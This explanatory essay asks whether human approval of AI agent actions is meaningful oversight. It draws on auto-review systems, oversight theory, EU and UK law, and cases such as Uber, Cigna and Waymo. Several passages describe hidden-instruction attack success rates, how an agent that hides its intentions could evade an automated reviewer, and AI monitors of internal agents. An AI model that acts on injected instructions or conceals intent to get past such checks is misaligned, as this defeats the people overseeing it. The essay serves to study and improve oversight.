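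*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) includes an illustrative snapshot of Codex at OpenAI, in which few requests reach a person under automated review. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. Under manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests. The paper also reports that the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of synthetic cases of overreach, which isn't directly comparable with auto mode's result on real cases.

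Unlike auto mode's reviewer, this one receives the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands. This lets it check whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it, but the agent's arguments or malicious text in those results could also mislead it.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against instructions hidden in outside content. The attacks succeeded 5.83 percent of the time against Codex with Auto-review and never against Claude Code in auto mode. They succeeded 19.03 percent of the time against Codex with full access but only 0.09 percent of the time against the Claude models without auto mode, so most of the gap between the products came from the underlying models. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

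Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

OpenAI leaves more individual decisions to the user in dots, its ChatGPT assistants that keep working between conversations. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes how a dot looks for ways to help in the background, using tools that can read the user's apps but not change them. An early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. For purchases, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a fingerprint or face scan.

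One approval can cover a lot of later activity. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that after a user approves a sign-in, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Counting approvals would treat a sign-in to an online shop as one decision, even though it gives the dot access to the account until the session ends.

OpenAI also relies on standing rules and automated checks. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, its workplace agents need human approval by default for actions that change data, but the agent's builder can alter this. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to set limits on spending, categories or time periods and leave the buying to the agent.

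### Plans, interruptions and finished work

If people no longer approve each action, they can spend the time on decisions that cover more of the work, such as whether to approve a plan. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject prompts to approve a single action. Reviewing a plan also takes much less time per action. Five minutes spent on a plan for 100 commands is three seconds per command. A user who rejects a plan can change the whole approach before the agent has done anything.

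The finance director could approve a plan each morning to pay all undisputed invoices due that week, up to $10,000 each. But the plan would not address a $40 freight charge. The agent may also depart from the plan, so the payment software would have to compare each payment with it.

Interrupting takes attention only when something seems wrong. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026. Blockchain News reports that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces the study's findings, which describe a shift from reviewing each action to stepping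 in when needed.

This is some evidence that experienced users who approve less haven't simply stopped paying attention. But people who approve each action can stop the agent by saying no, so they have less need to interrupt. Those who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as copied in The Greek Courier, acknowledges that some of the shift may reflect people changing the settings to suit themselves, because Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time. An interruption may also only redirect the work, so these figures don't show how much harm the users prevented.

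People can interrupt an agent only while they are watching it. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary. The engineer once started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m., and in the morning he found three proposed code changes. Nobody was there to interrupt the agent, but he could still review the changes before the company used them.

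Reviewing finished work suits code because a proposed change normally has no effect on the product until someone accepts it. But the review covers only what is in the change, so a reviewer could approve good code without learning that the agent had also sent a password to an outside server. More output also means more to review. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25 percent more proposed changes, so they may spend some of the time they save on approvals reading those changes.

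### Undo and prohibitions

Making mistakes reversible reduces the harm a wrong action does, which lowers the confidence an agent needs to act alone. If the invoice company always noticed wrong payments and could reverse each one for $5 instead of losing $50, the threshold would fall from 0.96 to 0.60. Whether an action is reversible can depend on the circumstances. A command that discards recent edits destroys work only if the user hasn't saved those edits in version control, so auto mode checks for unsaved work before deciding.

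Absolute bans require no human attention at the time of the action. Engineers at Nuro use their settings to ban recursive deletion, which removes a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. But a ban also blocks the rare legitimate action, which someone then has to do by hand.

Auto mode has its own hard denials, which block actions such as sending private code or secrets outside the organization. To take such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. But a model has to recognize that an action is forbidden, so the denials block only the leaks the model detects. Restricting the agent's account, as Yue could have done with her mailbox, doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

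### Whether an automated reviewer counts as human oversight

People arguably still oversee the agent through the reviewer. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) argues that oversight is a boundary that someone sets in advance and the system enforces and records. Auto mode fits much of this description. People write the rules about what to block, users can name the destinations they trust, and the user's messages determine what the agent may do. Finance directors control spending in much the same way, through policies that other people apply.

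An instruction like "clean up the PR" has to be interpreted, unlike a spending limit, which is the same whoever applies it. That interpretation caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined. In those cases the model decided what the user had permitted, and the user had no chance to correct it. Many users will also never have read the default rules, so Anthropic largely chose the boundary. In Codex, a user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer may deny it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

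The companies' descriptions support calling the automated reviewer a substitute. Anthropic describes it as "a substitute for a human approver", and the title of OpenAI's research post includes the phrase "without synchronous human oversight". An earlier OpenAI paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, lists approval, automatic monitoring and the ability to interrupt as separate practices. The experiment with testers suggests that a substitute may well be safer than the person it replaces, but using one still means that nobody considers most actions before they happen.

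An automated reviewer can also filter requests so that people have few enough to judge properly. Before auto mode, the Nuro engineer had built a prototype that approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Auto mode and Auto-review do much less of this filtering, because they normally return a blocked action to the agent. In OpenAI's snapshot, the agent found a safer route after four of the seven denials without involving the user. The other three reached the user because the agent had no other way forward, and they weren't necessarily the most dangerous.

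For individual actions, then, both products mainly replace human approval, and people have influence through rules, plans and reviews of finished work. A company that wants a filter can send the blocked actions to a person instead. Suppose the invoice company had an automated reviewer check all 1,000 payments, and it did as well as auto mode did on coding actions, which is far from certain. It would block about 41 of the 50 wrong payments and four of the 950 right ones. The clerk could review those 45 in two and a quarter hours, less than half the time her 100 requests take now. She would probably also catch more mistakes, because nine in ten of the payments she reviewed would be wrong. The other nine wrong payments would go through without her seeing them, just as a confident agent's mistakes do under a threshold.

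## What makes human oversight meaningful

Human oversight is meaningful when a person has the information, time, authority and skill to change what the system does. Someone with a formal role but little or no effect on the system provides only nominal oversight. For example, a clerk who clicks "approve" without reading may have the same formal role as one who studies every request. Philosophers and lawyers have tried to make this distinction more precise, but they disagree about whether to look mainly at the reviewer, the machine, or the organization that put them together.

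### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it named the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) noted that many governments and scholars had accepted the principle without a detailed theory of what it meant. They proposed one that also covers civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

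In "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" isn't enough for control. A person may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally, or may know too little to use that influence well. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but lacks meaningful control. Their account adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when they act through a process that is their own and responds to reasons.

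The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts in its environment, reliably enough that different reasons or facts would have led to different behavior. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of this condition with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It labeled new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf.

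An invoice agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose a finance director freezes payments to a supplier in a dispute, and the agent holds that supplier's invoices, but only because they arrive as scanned paper. The director seems to be in control. But if the supplier switches to electronic invoices, the agent will start paying them, and if she lifts the freeze, it will keep holding the scanned ones.

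The condition requires a system to track human reasons but leaves open whose. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control while resisting its operator, as long as it tracks the relevant reasons of its designers or of legislators. It can also be under such control while pursuing bad goals. People who disagree about which reasons are relevant will disagree about whether a system meets the condition. For example, a threshold based on the company's losses but not on a small supplier's unpaid wages might satisfy the finance director and not the supplier.

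The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs, operates or deploys a system be in a position to understand what it can do, how its use may affect the world, and that others may justifiably blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are extending an idea about individual responsibility to systems that involve many people and machines. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because of an earlier decision to drink.

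Users therefore have a duty to check in advance that a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty not to make that check unreasonably hard. A vendor that refuses to explain how its agent produces confidence scores would fail in that duty.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that an operator must decide on every attack shortly before it happens, while the legal scholar Mark Roorda argues that careful planning under NATO's targeting procedures can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that existing procedures will be enough for every future weapon. On their account, an invoice agent could be under meaningful human control without an approval gate, and a gate that sends many payments to a clerk wouldn't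 guarantee that control. Agent B gave high confidence scores to 45 of its 50 wrong payments, and it wouldn't track the company's reasons any better if its clerk read the approval requests more carefully.

They acknowledge that real systems won't always respond correctly and that someone has to set a reasonable standard of reliability for each purpose, but the theory doesn't supply that standard.

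### What the reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start with the human supervisor. They treat "effective" and "meaningful" oversight as the same thing and see its main purpose as reducing risk. A person can reliably reduce risk only if four conditions hold.

One condition for meaningful oversight is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues distinguish this from "pseudo-options", which only seem to give influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organization ignores by default. A real option can still be unattractive, as when an operator can halt a whole production line but doing so is expensive.

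The reviewer also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation, though not everything, to see the risk, what each intervention would do, and which would reduce the risk. For example, a programmer asked to approve "python3 setup.py" can refuse, but may have little idea what the script does.

Self-control means that the person can choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Whether a person has it depends heavily on the job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles where so little happens that a normal person can't help losing focus. Oversight fails there even if the person is conscientious and the controls work. If mind wandering causes most misses of rare targets, as one of the search experiments suggested, a queue with very few mistakes could undermine the reviewer's self-control.

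The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning the person must want to reduce the risk while giving other interests suitable weight. Conflicting roles can get in the way. A hiring manager who has to find the best candidates and also correct the software's unfairness may see these as competing tasks. Paperwork can also discourage reviewers from overruling the system if they have to file a report when they overrule it but not when they agree with it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the same four conditions, says designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that more motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

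According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome, so they summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A company can test for this by asking whether it would be fair to blame the clerk for missing a certain kind of mistake. If it would be unfair because she couldn't have known about the mistake or stopped it, she wasn't effectively overseeing that risk.

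A person can therefore oversee some of a system's risks and not others. The invoice clerk may meet all four conditions for the 100 payments in her queue, but she has no causal power over the rest. The finance director has some power over them because she can move the threshold. Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's parameters as a form of oversight. But to oversee those payments, she also needs to know about the mistakes the system makes above the threshold.

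The two accounts can therefore lead to different verdicts on the same company. Agent B's clerk may be an excellent overseer of everything she sees, even though the system as a whole fails the tracking condition. Payment software that automatically enforces the finance director's freeze follows the director's reasons well without any reviewer. The four conditions are more useful for designing the clerk's job, and tracking and tracing are better for finding what that job leaves out.

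Sterz and colleagues call the effectiveness of oversight a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They see this vagueness as necessary because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different kinds of supervision. But the vagueness also lets a company claim to meet every condition "sufficiently" while its reviewers miss most of the important problems.

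### When an oversight rule protects the system

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes the more radical objection that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

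None of those seven defines the word precisely. Together, they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information instead of depending on its output. Green argues that each of these requirements either fails to improve decisions or is extremely hard to achieve.

American judges are free to disregard software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. In several jurisdictions, they have often detained people the software recommended releasing, and have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations can increase misplaced trust, and in experiments automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

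If people can't supervise an algorithm well, requiring them to supervise it makes a bad algorithm look safe enough to use. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score that may not change any sentence can't improve any. Green adds that if the court didn't trust COMPAS without a judge's supervision, it had little evidence that supervision would make the score trustworthy.

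A vendor could defend Agent B in the same way. If told that the agent pays 45 wrong invoices a day, the vendor might reply that a trained clerk reviews the doubtful ones. The clerk does review them, but her work makes the system easier to defend without preventing the 45 wrong payments.

Green proposes moving the scrutiny earlier, before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to justify in writing why it wants to use the algorithm and provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. If an algorithm needs frequent correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

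Some of the evidence about reviewers is positive. Green reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's errors. Sterz and colleagues cite this and other cases in which operators caught mistakes, and warn against giving up on oversight before being clear about what it is. Green's evidence also comes mostly from predictions that algorithms may well make better than people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. It is less relevant to questions of permission, such as whether the finance director has frozen a supplier's payments.

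These objections weaken the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they don't remove the need for evidence that oversight works. An approval gate that catches 60 percent of overreach and one that catches 5 percent would both satisfy a rule that requires only a human in the loop.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as currently published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people assigned to do this must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

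The requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act are mostly duties to equip the reviewer. Article 26 adds that the organization using the system must give its reviewers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues find that the Article 14 list covers causal power, knowledge and self-control reasonably well, but that the Act barely addresses intentions. They also note that it mentions understanding the system's output but not its input. For example, an invoice clerk who understands what a score of 0.91 means still needs to see the invoice to judge whether to approve it.

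The provision on automation bias may be the weakest, because the experiments with trained participants showed that being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. But Article 14 begins with a general requirement that oversight be effective, so a company that only warned its reviewers about the bias might not have done enough. Courts will have to decide what "effective" means in particular cases.

The article's only numerical requirement applies to high-risk systems that identify people remotely, for example by face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There is an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under the law.

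Companies don't yet have to comply with the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems on the market before those dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. By the time of that update, the European standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. An agent that pays supplier invoices would probably not count as high-risk.

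Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, including for explicit consent, but even then a person can normally demand human intervention and contest the result.

An organization can avoid these restrictions by involving a person, which gives it a reason to involve that person as little as possible. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidance, which Green quotes as requiring oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidance, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

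According to Green, the guidance also warns that decisions may count as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. This rule works poorly when the system is usually right. If 96 of 100 payment requests are correct, a perfect clerk will approve 96, but a clerk could also approve 96 by rejecting four at random.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 in British law, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Act allows most such decisions, provided that people can learn about them, respond, get human intervention and contest them. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, an organization must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.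 The UK regulator had already written in 2020 that a human "rubber-stamp" doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22.

None of these laws sets a confidence threshold, a maximum workload or a minimum catch rate. A single number for every system would make little sense, since the harm from mistakes and the effort of review vary so much. But a company could give its reviewers training, authority and a stop button, as the AI Act requires, and still send them more requests than they can read. A regulator or court would have to decide whether that counted as effective oversight, probably after something had gone wrong.

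### Uber's reviewers and Cigna's doctors

Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers argued that these were automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and Uber replied that its employees had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted Uber's argument in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber hadn't shown the review to be much more than a symbolic act. Uber had given too little information about the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge, and had not discussed the accusations with the drivers in person.

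The court wanted proof that the reviewers had made a difference, and their presence alone didn't provide it. The ruling doesn't establish that they ignored the evidence, and they may have read every file. But Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers knew enough, which is one of the four conditions. The drivers could have supplied some of that knowledge, for instance by explaining an odd-looking trip.

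At Cigna, an American health insurer, software compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that the company accepted for it, and doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of only 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. The company said the software sped up payments for common, inexpensive procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case proceed.

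At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At the invoice clerk's three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours. Some reviews could have been careful, but a doctor who spent two minutes on one denial would use up the average time for a hundred. If the reported figure is right, the doctors had the authority to refuse and the training to judge, but no time to examine the cases.

Cigna's defense doesn't show that the doctors contributed anything to the decisions. Even if the software applied the company's rules correctly and nearly every denial was justified, that would be a good argument for automating the decisions. A patient told that a doctor had reviewed the claim would reasonably have believed that the doctor had read it.

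### The school bus in Austin

Oversight can also fail when the person has real influence. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of January 12, 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

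The car then sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No," and the car drove on past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody crashed. The US National Transportation Safety Board had not yet determined the probable cause when it published this account in March.

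Much of the system worked as intended. The car stopped, detected that its confidence was low, and sent a clear question to a human agent before acting. Unlike Cigna's doctors, the agent seems to have decided the outcome, since the car waited for the agent's answer and followed it, although the answer was wrong.

Oversight can be meaningful without being infallible, because a person with good information, enough time and real authority will still make mistakes. The NTSB's account of the Novi case doesn't describe what the agent could see or how long the agent took to reply, so it's hard to say whether the agent was in that position. If the agent had a clear picture and time to study it, the mistake was an ordinary human error. If the picture was blurred or the agent had to answer within a few seconds, the agent had authority but lacked the knowledge to use it well.

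A single answer, right or wrong, can't show whether the reviewer was paying attention. An agent who replied "Yes" to every such question without looking would have been right in Austin. Oversight therefore needs to be measured over many cases to distinguish attentive reviewers from lucky ones.

The agent may also not have known what "No" would do. The car's question was about a fact, but the answer worked as permission to proceed. If the question had been "May I pass this bus?", the agent might have looked again. Sterz and colleagues would count knowing this as part of epistemic access, since a reviewer needs to know the effects of each possible response.

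Another safeguard would be to let the car reject some of the remote agent's instructions. Senator Markey's office (2026) reports that all seven companies it questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, and that the Austin incident casts doubt on this claim. This safeguard would reduce the agent's power, and in the Austin case it would have made the street safer. But it could also lead a car with high confidence in its own assessment to ignore a correct warning. A sensible compromise is to let either the car or the agent stop the vehicle, and to require both to agree before it passes a school bus. This rule deliberately accepts more unnecessary waiting, because waiting too long behind a school bus does much less harm than hitting a child.

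### Who gets the blame

After an incident like this, the remote agent is easy to blame because the agent gave the wrong answer and there is a record of it. But the agent didn't write the question, choose the camera or decide how many cars each person should help.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where blame falls on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

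Green describes a case in which Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies that produced the system all blamed the people who had used it. The police chief called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" on national television and said the detective and the commanding officer had since faced discipline. Green accepts that the two officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but places the main responsibility on the chief and the vendors, who had introduced a tool known to be less accurate on Black faces in the large American city with the highest share of Black residents.

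The detective could still have checked the match before arresting anyone, and the chief's own statement that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time was an excellent reason to do so. Both the detective and the leadership share the blame. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same outcome, each for what they could have known and changed.

Suppose the invoice company raises the threshold until the clerk gets 250 requests a day, when she has time for 160, and tells her to clear the queue every evening. She approves a duplicate payment of $9,000 that she had 40 seconds to check. Her name is on the approval, but she didn't choose the threshold or the staffing and wasn't allowed to work more slowly. By the standard of Sterz and colleagues, she wasn't effectively overseeing that payment and isn't fully responsible for it. The person who set her workload is more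 responsible for it than she is.

People may sense when their oversight isn't meaningful. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured how overseers saw their own role. A manager or a court might judge them differently, which is what makes a moral crumple zone unfair.

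The tracing condition requires a person who is in a position to understand the system and its effects, so a company can't satisfy it just by appointing someone to sign off and take the blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that holding people responsible for what they couldn't control is unfair and may be hard to enforce in court.

The table applies the conditions from both accounts to the invoice company and shows how each can exist on paper only.

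| Condition | What it looks like when it is only nominal |
|---|---|
| Causal power | The clerk can reject a payment, but the software sends the money after ten minutes anyway |
| Epistemic access | The request shows the amount and the supplier's name, but not the invoice or the order |
| Self-control | The clerk has 40 seconds for a three-minute review and can't slow down |
| Fitting intentions | Her bonus depends on clearing the queue, and only rejections require a written report |
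| Tracking | The agent holds a disputed supplier's invoices only because they arrive as scans |
| Tracing | The manager who signs for the system has no way to find out how it produces its scores |

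## How to test whether an approval gate is real oversight

Any of these failures can leave a company's records looking normal. A clerk who approves without reading can have the same approval rate as one who reads everything and finds little wrong, so that rate, probably the most quoted figure about human oversight, isn't enough to distinguish them. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

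A careful reviewer would also approve 97 percent if only 3 percent of requests deserved rejection. Let *w* be the share of requests that are wrong, *d* the catch rate, and *f* the share of right requests that the reviewer rejects. The approval rate is

1 − *wd* − (1 − *w*)*f*

Very different reviewers can arrive at the same figure:

| Reviewer | Requests that are wrong | Wrong requests rejected | Right requests rejected | Approval rate |
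|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Rejects at random | 3% | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| Misses half | 6% | 50% | 0% | 97% |
| Objects to the wrong things | 3% | 10% | 2.8% | 97% |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Unlike an inattentive reviewer, who rejects right and wrong requests equally often, an attentive reviewer rejects wrong requests more often.

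The approval rate is still useful in one extreme case, when the reviewer approves everything. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for overseeing AI in software security, compares how often a reviewer overrules a machine with how often the machine is wrong. A clerk who approves 1,000 requests in a row, 50 of them wrong, has caught none of the errors. If she rejects 50, the matching rates prove little, because the requests she rejected may not be the ones that were wrong.

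Asking approvers how well they are doing isn't enough to establish that an approval gate is real oversight. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident even as they missed defects that produced no visible error. They missed these defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

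### Planting wrong requests

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to slip requests known to be wrong into the queue and count the rejections. Anthropic did this once with each of 1,053 testers in an experiment, and airports do it routinely. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a gun or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag, and the software records whether the screener spots it. Many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports under EU rules, screeners who score too low must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a similar American system with monthly checks and a secret target score.

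*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies do the same by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, in the work of their internal agents. Pistillo and colleagues note that US clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results the regulator knows and the laboratory doesn't. Outside testers have planted failures to check the AI monitors that watch coding agents, but the paper reports that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

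At the invoice company, the finance director could add one wrong invoice to the clerk's queue each day and have software cancel the payment whatever the clerk decides. If the clerk rejects 20 of the first 50, her measured catch rate is 40 percent, but the true rate could be from about 28 to 54 percent. Over that range, the cost rule gives thresholds from 0.86 to 0.93. Narrowing the range to 35 to 45 percent would take about 400 planted invoices.

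Planted mistakes can be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. About a third looked unrealistic, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lying on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. Screeners at that airport detected 88 percent of projected threats, but they may have caught some of them by noticing that the image was fake. A clerk could likewise learn to recognize planted invoices if they always have round totals. The company can avoid this by copying the agent's past mistakes and changing the names and amounts.

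Undercover tests at American airports produced much worse results. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, reported that screeners, their equipment or their procedures failed more than half the time. Asked whether the failure rate was 80 percent, their source replied, "You are in the ballpark." The gap between that and 88 percent detection doesn't measure how much projected images overstate detection, because the undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint. In an earlier round in 2015, inspectors hid the items on their bodies, where no baggage X-ray would show them. But the contrast shows why a good score on planted images doesn't guarantee that the checkpoint works.

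Planting mistakes also makes them more common, and people catch a larger share of mistakes when they see them often. Agent B's clerk gets five wrong payments in 100 requests, so five planted ones a day would nearly double the share of wrong payments. She might do well during a test week and then do worse once the planting stops. Airports plant threats permanently, partly to keep screeners used to seeing threats and partly to give them feedback. If a company also plants mistakes permanently, it measures how well its reviewers normally perform.

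A clerk who rejects everything would catch every planted invoice, so the company also has to count the right payments she rejects.

### Auditing actions that no one reviewed

Planted requests measure what happens in the approval queue, so they can't reveal mistakes in payments the agent makes alone. To find those mistakes, someone has to check a random sample of such payments against their orders and delivery records.

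An auditor who checks 300 such payments and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident, by the rule of three, that the error rate is below 3/300, or 1 percent. The audit takes 15 hours and costs $600.

Checking a sample of 300 payments would quickly reveal Agent B's errors. Of the 900 payments a day that B makes alone, 45 are wrong, so the sample would contain about 15 of them. Agent A makes only five wrong payments among its 900, and a sample of 300 would have about a one in five chance of containing none. Even a sample with no errors wouldn't show that A makes no unseen mistakes, because its error rate could still be 1 percent, or nine wrong payments a day.

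If the auditor notices only 40 percent of mistakes, the limit would be 2.5 percent, or about 22 wrong payments a day. It therefore makes sense to give the auditor more time and better records than the clerk has.

Random audits are much less useful for rare disasters. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that the company's internal agents produce roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts, or records of their work, each week. AI monitors flag about 100,000 of these, and people review about 50 of the flagged ones. Those 50 reviews provide no direct evidence about what the monitors missed. Auditing 300 random unflagged transcripts would help, but a clean result would still be consistent with up to a million bad ones a week. Planting examples of such rare harm is a better test.

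The company should also recheck some of the payments that the clerk approved. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates mistakes in an American food benefit program, where staff correct the errors that an AI flags. In one version, they also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the AI flagged only 60 percent of the errors it could detect, flag-only review met the study's target in 17 jurisdictions and the combined version in 25. The combined version was less effective when staff failed to correct flagged errors, because no one looked at those cases again.

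### Whether changed decisions are better decisions

A company might count how often the reviewer changes the outcome. This is better evidence of influence than a count of approvals, but the changes could make the outcome worse.

In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a biased AI. According to EU Policy Lab (2024), the overseers largely ignored the advice. They had the power to disagree, but EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow the advice whether or not the system was programmed for fairness. They therefore weren't selectively rejecting unfair recommendations, even though departing from the advice so often could make them look independent. Fair advice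 reduced gender bias in the final decisions but didn't eliminate it, so improving the system did some good that oversight hadn't.

Suppose Agent B's clerk rejects 30 of her 100 daily requests at random. On average, she stops 1.5 wrong payments, which saves $75, and blocks 28.5 correct ones, which costs $285 at $10 each. Her rejections therefore cost the company a net $210 a day, not counting her pay.

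If Agent A's clerk did the same, her random rejections would save $510 a day, because 45 of her 100 requests are wrong. So a reviewer's changes can help on average even if she isn't paying attention. The company should compare the share of wrong payments among the clerk's rejections with the share in her whole queue. If both are 45 percent, she is picking out wrong payments no better than chance.

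This comparison requires knowing which rejections were correct. A company can usually find out with invoices, since a supplier who is owed money will complain and send proof, but an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

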